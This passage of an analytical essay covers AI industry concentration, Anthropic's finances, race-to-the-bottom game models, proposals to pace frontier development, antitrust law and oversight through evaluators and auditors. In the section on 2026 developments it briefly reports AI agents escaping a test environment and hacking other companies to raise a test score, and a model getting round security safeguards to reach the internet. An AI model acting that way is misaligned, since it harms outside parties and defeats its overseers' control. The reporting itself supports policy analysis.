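Now let firms spend to make their products better, and let customers move to better products. Sutton calls this spending an *endogenous* sunk cost, because firms choose how large it is. If making a product 1% better requires β% more spending, the number of firms solves

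N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

The market's revenue cancels out of the equation, so a β of 2.67 leaves room for three firms and a β of 4.5 leaves room for four, whether the market is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion. A larger market leads each firm to spend more but doesn't attract more firms.

AI development fits this description fairly well, because the cost of training a leading model has risen along with the revenue it can earn. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. The larger figure may include the smaller one, because their sum exceeds what the company's quarterly accounts allow. Even if it does, research took about three quarters of the computing bill.

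In Sutton's model, each of N firms spends 1/N of its revenue on quality. Anthropic spent 45% to 60% of its revenue on research computing in that half-year. That share implies room for about two firms, but this estimate is too low because a fast-growing firm spends for next year's sales. If the spending is meant to support three times as much revenue, the share falls to 15% to 20%, and there is room for five to seven firms.

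The theory also depends on customers wanting the best model. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. They expect intense competition behind the frontier. The two leaders' joint share then depends on how much of the world's work needs a frontier model.

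Nothing in Sutton's theory protects a particular firm, just as the consolidation of American car making did not protect Ford.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic expects a stronger loop, in which AI does the research. Its *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for the point at which AI agents can build and train models themselves, so that each version of Claude could improve the next, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing, closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

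Anthropic's internal figures show a large speed-up in some kinds of work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

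In one test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

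The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go, a rule called Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make the job only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

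Outsiders have reason to discount some of this. Anthropic published the essay at about the time it first filed to go public, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". The speed-test results are harder to dismiss than the forecasts, though they cover a narrow task.

#### Would faster research widen the lead?

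AI that speeds up the leader's research also speeds up rivals' research once they have AI of the same quality. Suppose a follower moves along the leader's path three months behind. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is 19% ahead. If progress accelerates to tenfold a year, the leader is 78% ahead, but the follower is still three months behind, and the percentage gap narrows again when progress slows. The lag grows only if the leader has something that the follower won't have three months later.

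A secret method could give the leader a growing advantage, and so could a larger stock of chips. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where AI does all the research, the supply of compute largely determines how fast research advances. That would favour the largest owners of chips, such as Google.

Anthropic also writes as though it could lose its lead. It says that if one laboratory paused alone, a different firm would take the lead.

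### From Anthropic's revenue to transformative AI

In early 2026, the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen used Anthropic's growth to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI he means AI so useful that removing it would slow AI research more than removing the people would. His argument is as follows.

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may go on doing so.
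2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

The upper limit of $10 trillion is about a tenth of the world economy. Larsen reasoned that if one firm earned that much, AI as a whole would probably account for at least half of the economy, which is hard to see happening without AGI. He also found it dubious to extrapolate from past growth to future growth, and expected the trend to slow at some point.

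If Anthropic's revenue did keep growing tenfold a year, it would also far exceed OpenAI's. One reply to Larsen extended Anthropic's trend and OpenAI's slower one, and projected revenue of $1 trillion for Anthropic and $250 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2027, then $10 trillion and $800 billion a year later. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would be 80% and then 93%.

Critics objected that the argument is circular. If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion only with AGI, the chance that it earns that much by 2028 can't be higher than the chance of AGI by 2028. Someone who doubts that AGI is near will therefore doubt the revenue forecast at least as much. One critic compared the argument to predicting that a puppy will become a giant dog because it doubled in size over a few weeks.

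Defenders answered that there is no reason to expect giant puppies, but there is a plain reason to think that AI could do most of the work people do. They argued that revenue is evidence because it measures how fast AI is improving. This reply saves part of the argument, since the trend so far is evidence about AI's usefulness, but extending the trend to $10 trillion adds no further evidence.

The objection about compute is more useful for the question of dominance. Anthropic's compute was likely to triple in a year, so tenfold revenue growth would require more than three times as much revenue from each chip. The objection looked wrong at first, because Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone and its revenue per compute dollar rose 3.7-fold in the year to the second quarter. It has looked stronger since the summer. Tenfold annual growth from $9 billion would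 have reached about $61 billion by the end of October. Anthropic was well ahead of that at $81 billion, but its growth since July had been far slower than tenfold a year.

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year for two more years while its compute tripled each year, its revenue per chip would rise about elevenfold. Compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so if the cost of a chip did not change, that share would fall to about 4%. A rival with equally good models could then charge a fifth of Anthropic's price and still cover its computing bill several times over. Customers would leave Anthropic if such a rival existed. The extrapolation therefore assumes Anthropic's dominance and is not evidence for it.

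### Customers who buy from both

A feedback loop can widen the leader's advantage only if the leader's customers stay. The best data on this come from Ramp, whose expense software records what American businesses pay for. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* found that 35.8% of the businesses Ramp tracks paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3% paid Anthropic. By April 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

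OpenAI's lead of more than twenty points disappeared in six months. Anthropic gained 20 points, while OpenAI lost only 3.5. Most of the change came from businesses that started paying Anthropic without leaving OpenAI.

The same Ramp report found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. Those customers would be about 15% of all businesses, far more than OpenAI's net loss, so either OpenAI replaced many of the customers it lost, or many of the "switchers" kept their old vendor or came from a vendor other than OpenAI. The report also found that 52% of the businesses that used either firm used both, which, together with the adoption rates, implies that about 23% of all businesses paid both firms in April. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that this share was 16% in the winter, up from 8% a year before.

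Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, offers two explanations for the overlap. Different teams may prefer different models, which gives a company a lasting reason to pay for two. Or businesses may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one, in which case the overlap will shrink as they choose. The second explanation would favour a tipping market, in which most spending goes to whichever product is better at the time. The overlap has grown until now, which fits the first explanation, but it would also grow early in a trial period.

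Okta, which sells sign-in software to large companies, found a similar shift. The share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June 2026. Okta presents itself as neutral among AI providers, so it benefits commercially when customers use several. But it doesn't count companies that reach models through a cloud provider, and many of those can change models without signing a new contract.

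Anthropic's adoption has since risen to 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The gain that month was 0.34 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in April. Adoption is measured by the number of businesses, not their spending, so a company that pays for ten subscriptions counts as much as one that runs its whole software department on Claude. Since Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending about ninefold in a year, its revenue can grow quickly even while adoption stalls.

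Easy switching makes each lead easier to lose, so any one firm is less likely to dominate for long. But it also makes shocks to market share larger, which makes high concentration more likely at any given moment.

### Cheaper models and imitation

Ramp's economist names rising use of cheaper models as a threat to both leading developers, and also points to what he calls mediocre adoption of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, such as Z.ai's, and many competing companies run them.

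How much business open-weight models take from frontier developers depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a frontier model completes 950 of 1,000 tasks for $100 and an open-weight model completes 850 for $10. The extra $90 buys 100 more completed tasks, at 90 cents each. A bank checking contracts would pay that, while a shop sorting customer emails might not. The frontier developer keeps the demanding work, but cheap models limit what it can charge for the rest. That limit will spread to more work, because next year's cheap models will do some of what only a frontier model can do today.

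*Distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers, speeds this up because a developer can learn from the leader without repeating all the research behind its model. The further behind a firm is, the more it can learn this way, so distillation acts like a negative b. If the loop alone would widen the log ratio between two firms by 65% in a year, as it does when b is 0.25, and imitation alone would halve it, together they would shrink it by about 18% a year.

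A distilled model is seldom better than the model it copies, so distillation can keep followers close without putting any of them ahead. A leader can also keep its best model for internal use, where rivals can't query it. This would protect any advantage the model gives the leader in research, but the model would bring in revenue only through the products it helps to build.

### Rivals with larger cash flows

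Firms that lead other markets can pay for compute even if they don't lead in AI. Alphabet's operations generated about $125 billion of cash in 2024, nearly as much as the $141.1 billion that, according to Parekh, Anthropic had raised in total by mid-2026. Alphabet can run Gemini at a loss for years and still buy the next generation of chips with cash from its other businesses.

As Anthropic grows, part of the revenue that is supposed to build its advantage pays for the data centres of competitors that could take its customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic has promised to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute. Huxiu's Chinese summary of the filing, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), breaks this down into about $115 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. All three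 companies also resell Claude.

These companies have reasons not to compete with Anthropic, since it is one of their largest buyers of compute. But they already have cash, chips and customers, and need only a competitive model to challenge it.

### Commitments if growth slows

The loop can also work in reverse. A developer orders compute years ahead, assuming its revenue will grow, and owes much of the money even if customers don't come. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

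Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Such contracts would make its lead more durable but lower its revenue per unit of use.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could easily cover its losses in the first year of a revenue plateau. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion, the third-quarter pace without the donation charges, it would lose about $12 billion after paying the first year's $70.7 billion in commitments. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion.

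After the first year, payments rise to roughly $117 billion a year, since about half of the $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic would then lose about $58 billion a year and run out of money around the beginning of 2030 unless it raised more, resold capacity or renegotiated its contracts. Stock market investors might well provide more, but probably on worse terms for a company that had stopped growing.

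Friar wrote in January that OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. If AI spending levelled off, a developer that had ordered less would have lower costs and could undercut the leader's prices or rent the leader's unused chips at a discount.

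## Would fewer leading developers race less?

If OpenAI spends an extra month testing a model, Anthropic and Google gain a month on OpenAI. *Racing* means cutting safety effort to avoid falling behind in this way, for example by shortening tests or training a new model before anyone knows why the last one misbehaved. In game theorists' models of such races, how far apart the leaders are matters at least as much as how many there are. An industry with only one or two leading developers would therefore not necessarily be safer, even though each would have fewer rivals to fear.

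### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

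A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.7, its score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. B can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting A win would give B only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so B cuts its safety.

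If A chooses 0.6 instead, B must choose a safety level below 0.3 to win. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B no longer gains by undercutting. A therefore chooses 0.6, the safest level at which it still wins, and the risk of disaster is 40%.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team gains by undercutting whenever s − Δ > (1 − e) × s. The leader's safety level is therefore

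s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity still at 0.5, A can take every precaution if it leads by 0.5 or more, but a lead of 0.05 lowers its safety level to 0.1 and raises the risk of disaster to 90%. Two nearly equal teams race hardest because either can win by cutting safety slightly.

### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so capability counts for more when µ is larger. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and enmity = 1.

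| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, mainly because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. That gap averages µ / (n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A smaller µ also narrows the gap. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving µ raises the risk from 42% to 67%, the same as adding three more teams. Halving enmity instead lowers the risk to 23%.

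Knowledge raises the risk in this example because a team that sees a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

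Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would usually reduce the risk. But their model assumes a race with a single winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once, whereas AI developers release models every few months, earn money in between and can react to what rivals do.

### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can set their speed at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Racing means going at full speed regardless of safety research, which has much the same effect as cutting safety effort. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety research.

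A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the yearly risk λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

| Yearly risk of disaster | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms that start level cannot keep pacing |
| Between the two thresholds | Both firms may race, or both may pace |
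| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, and racing regardless cannot |

In an example with invented numbers, safety research runs at half of full speed, α is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the yearly discount rate is 0.15. A year at full speed then raises a firm's profit by 82% if its rival stands still, but by only about 11% if the rival advances too. The thresholds are risks of 5% and 30% a year.

At a risk of 10%, it is worth ten years of current profit to each firm if both pace, and 6.7 years if both race. Both firms prefer pacing together, but each will race if it expects the other to. The risk depends on the more advanced firm, so if the two are equally advanced, a firm that slows down alone loses business and is no safer.

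Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms are better off because a firm that trusts its rival to pace also wants to pace. Faster safety research also helps. At 80% of full speed, the thresholds in the example fall to 2% and 12%.

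Trust between the firms depends on how soon each would find out that its rival was developing a model in secret. In the example with a 10% risk, pacing holds with a delay of up to about 22 months. If the risk is 6%, the limit is under five months, because the firms have less to lose from a race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who can report on unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. Such a team can use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much safety to cut. If firms choose repeatedly, each can use that knowledge to hold back for as long as its rival does.

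Fudenberg and Koh describe several related models. De Mesquita and colleagues (2026), like Armstrong and colleagues, study firms that choose once and may sacrifice safety to finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a team can benefit from delay by learning more about a risky technology before using it.

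### One firm far ahead

The models differ most on the effect of a clear lead. In the one-winner race, the leader can give up some of its lead for safety without losing anything, as long as it still finishes first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every bit of lead earns profit, so giving any up is expensive.

Suppose the leader is six months of full-speed work ahead and just level with safety research. If it paces by slowing to half speed while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up in a year. Pacing benefits the leader because the rival may then pace too, but a longer lead delays that benefit. In the example with a 10% risk, a leader up to about 11 months ahead does better by pacing, and a leader further ahead does better by racing permanently. A leader with an enormous lead would pace only if the risk were above 30% a year.

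If the rival is certain to keep racing, even a small lead isn't worth giving up when risk is in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only 1.5%, so a modest concern for people outside the firm would reverse the choice. They assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and note that firms that also counted social losses would be more willing to slow down.

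*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated race and could choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe choices were less common among players who were ahead and more common among those who were behind. This supports the idea that leaders relax, at least among people playing a game for small stakes. But a dominant firm may still be surrounded by less careful followers, whose models could do harm.

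A leader's behaviour therefore depends on what it expects to gain from its lead. A company that expects the first firm with self-improving AI to win everything is in a situation close to the one-winner race, and a safe margin would let it slow down. A company whose customers pay more for each improvement has less reason to slow down, especially if it has promised investors growth.

### Two firms close together

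Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this case. Revenue is a poor measure of capability, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the one-winner race, two firms are in the most danger when they are this close. Each can overtake the other by cutting safety slightly, so neither can take many precautions without risking a loss.

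When firms choose repeatedly, being nearly equal can also make cooperation easier. Two level firms gain from racing mostly by taking business from each other, so their gains cancel out and they lose little by pacing. That is why level firms in the example can keep pacing at a risk of 5% a year, while a leader far ahead needs a risk of 30%. Nearly equal firms can race the hardest or cooperate the most stably, depending on what each expects of the other.

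Early moves may settle those expectations. In the experiment, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and their first choices predicted their later ones. If AI developers behave similarly, one secret training run could do lasting damage to a truce.

### Several firms that keep overtaking each other

When the leader changes often, a delay uses up a larger share of each lead. Waiting two months uses up a twelfth of the lead for a firm that expects to stay ahead for two years, but half for a firm that expects to stay ahead for four months. Many businesses already pay for more than one AI provider, so spending can move quickly to whichever model is best.

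*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which firms earn money in every round and share it in proportion to their speed. If a firm that ignores safety moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the round's earnings instead of 50%. But customers may discover its carelessness and reject its product, leaving it with nothing. Leaving aside disasters and the final prize, ignoring safety lowers the firm's expected earnings once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

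However, a firm that expects to regain the lead in a few months has less reason to panic when it loses it. When firms overtake each other often, a firm loses more by delaying a release, but it is also more likely to recover after falling behind. Firms race hardest when leads are short and they believe one lead will soon become permanent.

More firms also make it more likely that at least one takes a dangerous step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. If each firm independently has a 10% chance of taking such a step, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two firms and 41% with five. The same work warns that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

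### What developers did in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a test. According to Axios, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced it to pause model training.

A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories want the means to slow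 down if it becomes necessary, but the letter commits nobody to slowing down now. OpenAI backed the letter in similar terms, saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, citing the Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the related point in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for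 safety work before the next replaces it.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The other two are common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the same position with investors in October. Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing as saying that the company will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, because it thinks the rest of the plan is useless unless the whole industry takes part. A firm in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model would say the same if it doubted that its rivals would follow.

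A month later Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. For a company three months ahead, a full stop of six weeks would use up about half the lead. Anthropic's delay used up less of its lead than a full stop would have if it kept improving its existing models.

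Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November, proposed that Congress legislate on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. Parekh, citing Reuters, says Amodei has in mind a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two waits roughly measures how much more delay a leader will accept if its rivals must wait too.

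OpenAI has also slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delay, so investors seemed unconcerned. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that short delays harm developers less than they fear.

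Critics doubt the leader's motives as well as its methods. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. A uniform slowdown would preserve its lead. Amodei responds to a different criticism, that a safety-minded company should not be in front at all. He argues that a leader can pull rivals towards good practice, which he calls a race to the top, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, so setting one doesn't justify speeding up the field.

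### Competition law and joint slowdowns

The firms could try to escape the dilemma by signing an agreement, but Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output as among the clearest violations. It is unclear whether a joint delay in training or releasing models would count as one.

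A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

The law gives firms more room to hold back without an agreement. A firm may slow down on its own or decide independently to match what it sees a rival doing. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. The truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires no contract, only that firms can see each other's progress and expect rivals to respond to what they do. But antitrust officials have brought cases over public invitations to limit competition, so a chief executive who offers to slow down if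 a named rival does the same takes a legal risk.

Government can remove that risk by imposing the limit itself or by exempting an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that such intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Whether it would depends largely on who has to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower goes at full speed until it catches the leader, so the lead shrinks. A legal wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would work similarly. A limit on every developer would preserve the present order, which would strengthen Karpf's objection.

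### Rivals outside an agreement

An American limit would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose they are nine months behind and American firms slow to half speed. Chinese developers would catch up in 18 months at full speed, or in three years if export controls on chips held them to three-quarters of full speed. How long American firms could slow down before being caught therefore depends on their lead over Chinese developers and on how fast those developers can go. It doesn't depend on the lead between the two American firms.

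Imitation may lengthen the time followers need to catch up if the leaders slow down. Followers that train on answers from the leaders' models would have less to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too. But a follower that has closed most of the gap would have to rely on its own research, so slower American models would delay it less.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes seeking agreement with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Fudenberg and Koh cite a harsher proposal, from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) among others, in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres sustains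 cooperation between the two countries.

There are possible outsiders besides China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that a 2020 survey found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and that people in several of them dismissed safety concerns. Few such projects could afford to train a frontier model today, but as training costs fall, more of them could reach the capabilities at which the leaders had agreed to slow down.

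## Are one or two dominant developers easier to oversee and regulate?

A regulator needs fewer staff to inspect two laboratories than twenty, and it can get to know each one better. But the two laboratories would be far richer than the regulator, and the government might rely on their models for its own work. In 2026 the US government relied on voluntary agreements with the leading developers but also fought one of them in court, so the evidence is mixed.

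### What becomes easier with few developers

Governments struggle to hire the specialists needed to test new models. If each frontier developer released six models a year and a team of evaluators needed four weeks for each, one team could test about 12 a year. Five developers would then need two and a half teams, and twenty would need ten. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviews a framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the institute thinks that government evaluators could work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A weakness of the framework is that CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.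 Each additional developer would make missed deadlines more likely.

With few developers, a single evaluator can also see most of the frontier. Under Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access like that of employees. The company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish their own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR therefore works at both leading developers and can compare them. No law requires either company to continue its arrangement.

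Agreements also need fewer signatures when there are fewer developers. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four layers of checks, including outside assessment and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

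The accord gained deadlines in December. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the White House task force on AI, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. After the task force met with the six companies (SpaceX now owns xAI), the White House said that they had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that they also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Sixty companies could hardly have agreed on these dates in two months. But each company chooses its own auditor, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

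#### Who can afford the rules

Large developers can more easily afford to comply with strict rules. Suppose audits, security and paperwork cost $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. That would be 0.025% of Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion and 2% of Moonshot's $1 billion. It would have been 27% of Z.ai's run rate in January 2026, before its revenue grew sharply.

Rich firms can also pay for more of the harm they cause. If a developer has $1 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it too little reason to be careful. A developer with $100 billion would bear the whole expected cost. Some disasters, though, would cost more than any firm could pay. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance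 industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### What becomes harder

An auditor with ten equal clients loses a tenth of its income if one leaves. An auditor with two loses half, so it has a much stronger reason to avoid upsetting either. A law can reduce this pressure by licensing auditors, assigning them to companies or paying them from a common fund.

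#### Lobbying and the leaked bill

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups lobby more effectively than large ones because each member gets more of the benefit. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and winning it costs $50 million. A firm with 45% of the market gains $450 million and will pay the whole cost, while a firm with 1% gains $10 million and will wait for someone else to pay. Two large rivals might also lobby against each other, but they have many interests in common.

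The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 gives some idea of what a leading developer asks for. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points to three provisions. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or official standard. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court must also consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

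The third provision would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards of its own, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Hashim concludes that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. But he considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the main bill then before Congress.

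Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei called for tougher legislation in an essay the following month.

*Regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, can take two forms here. Sacks fears rules so costly that they keep new firms out, while Hashim fears rules too weak to restrain existing firms. One bill could do both, by requiring a great deal of paperwork and making it nearly impossible to block a model. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, explains the draft differently. He thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce rules on everyone. That is plausible given how the government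 treated the company in 2026, and it would mean that political hostility also leads to weaker safety proposals.

#### Information

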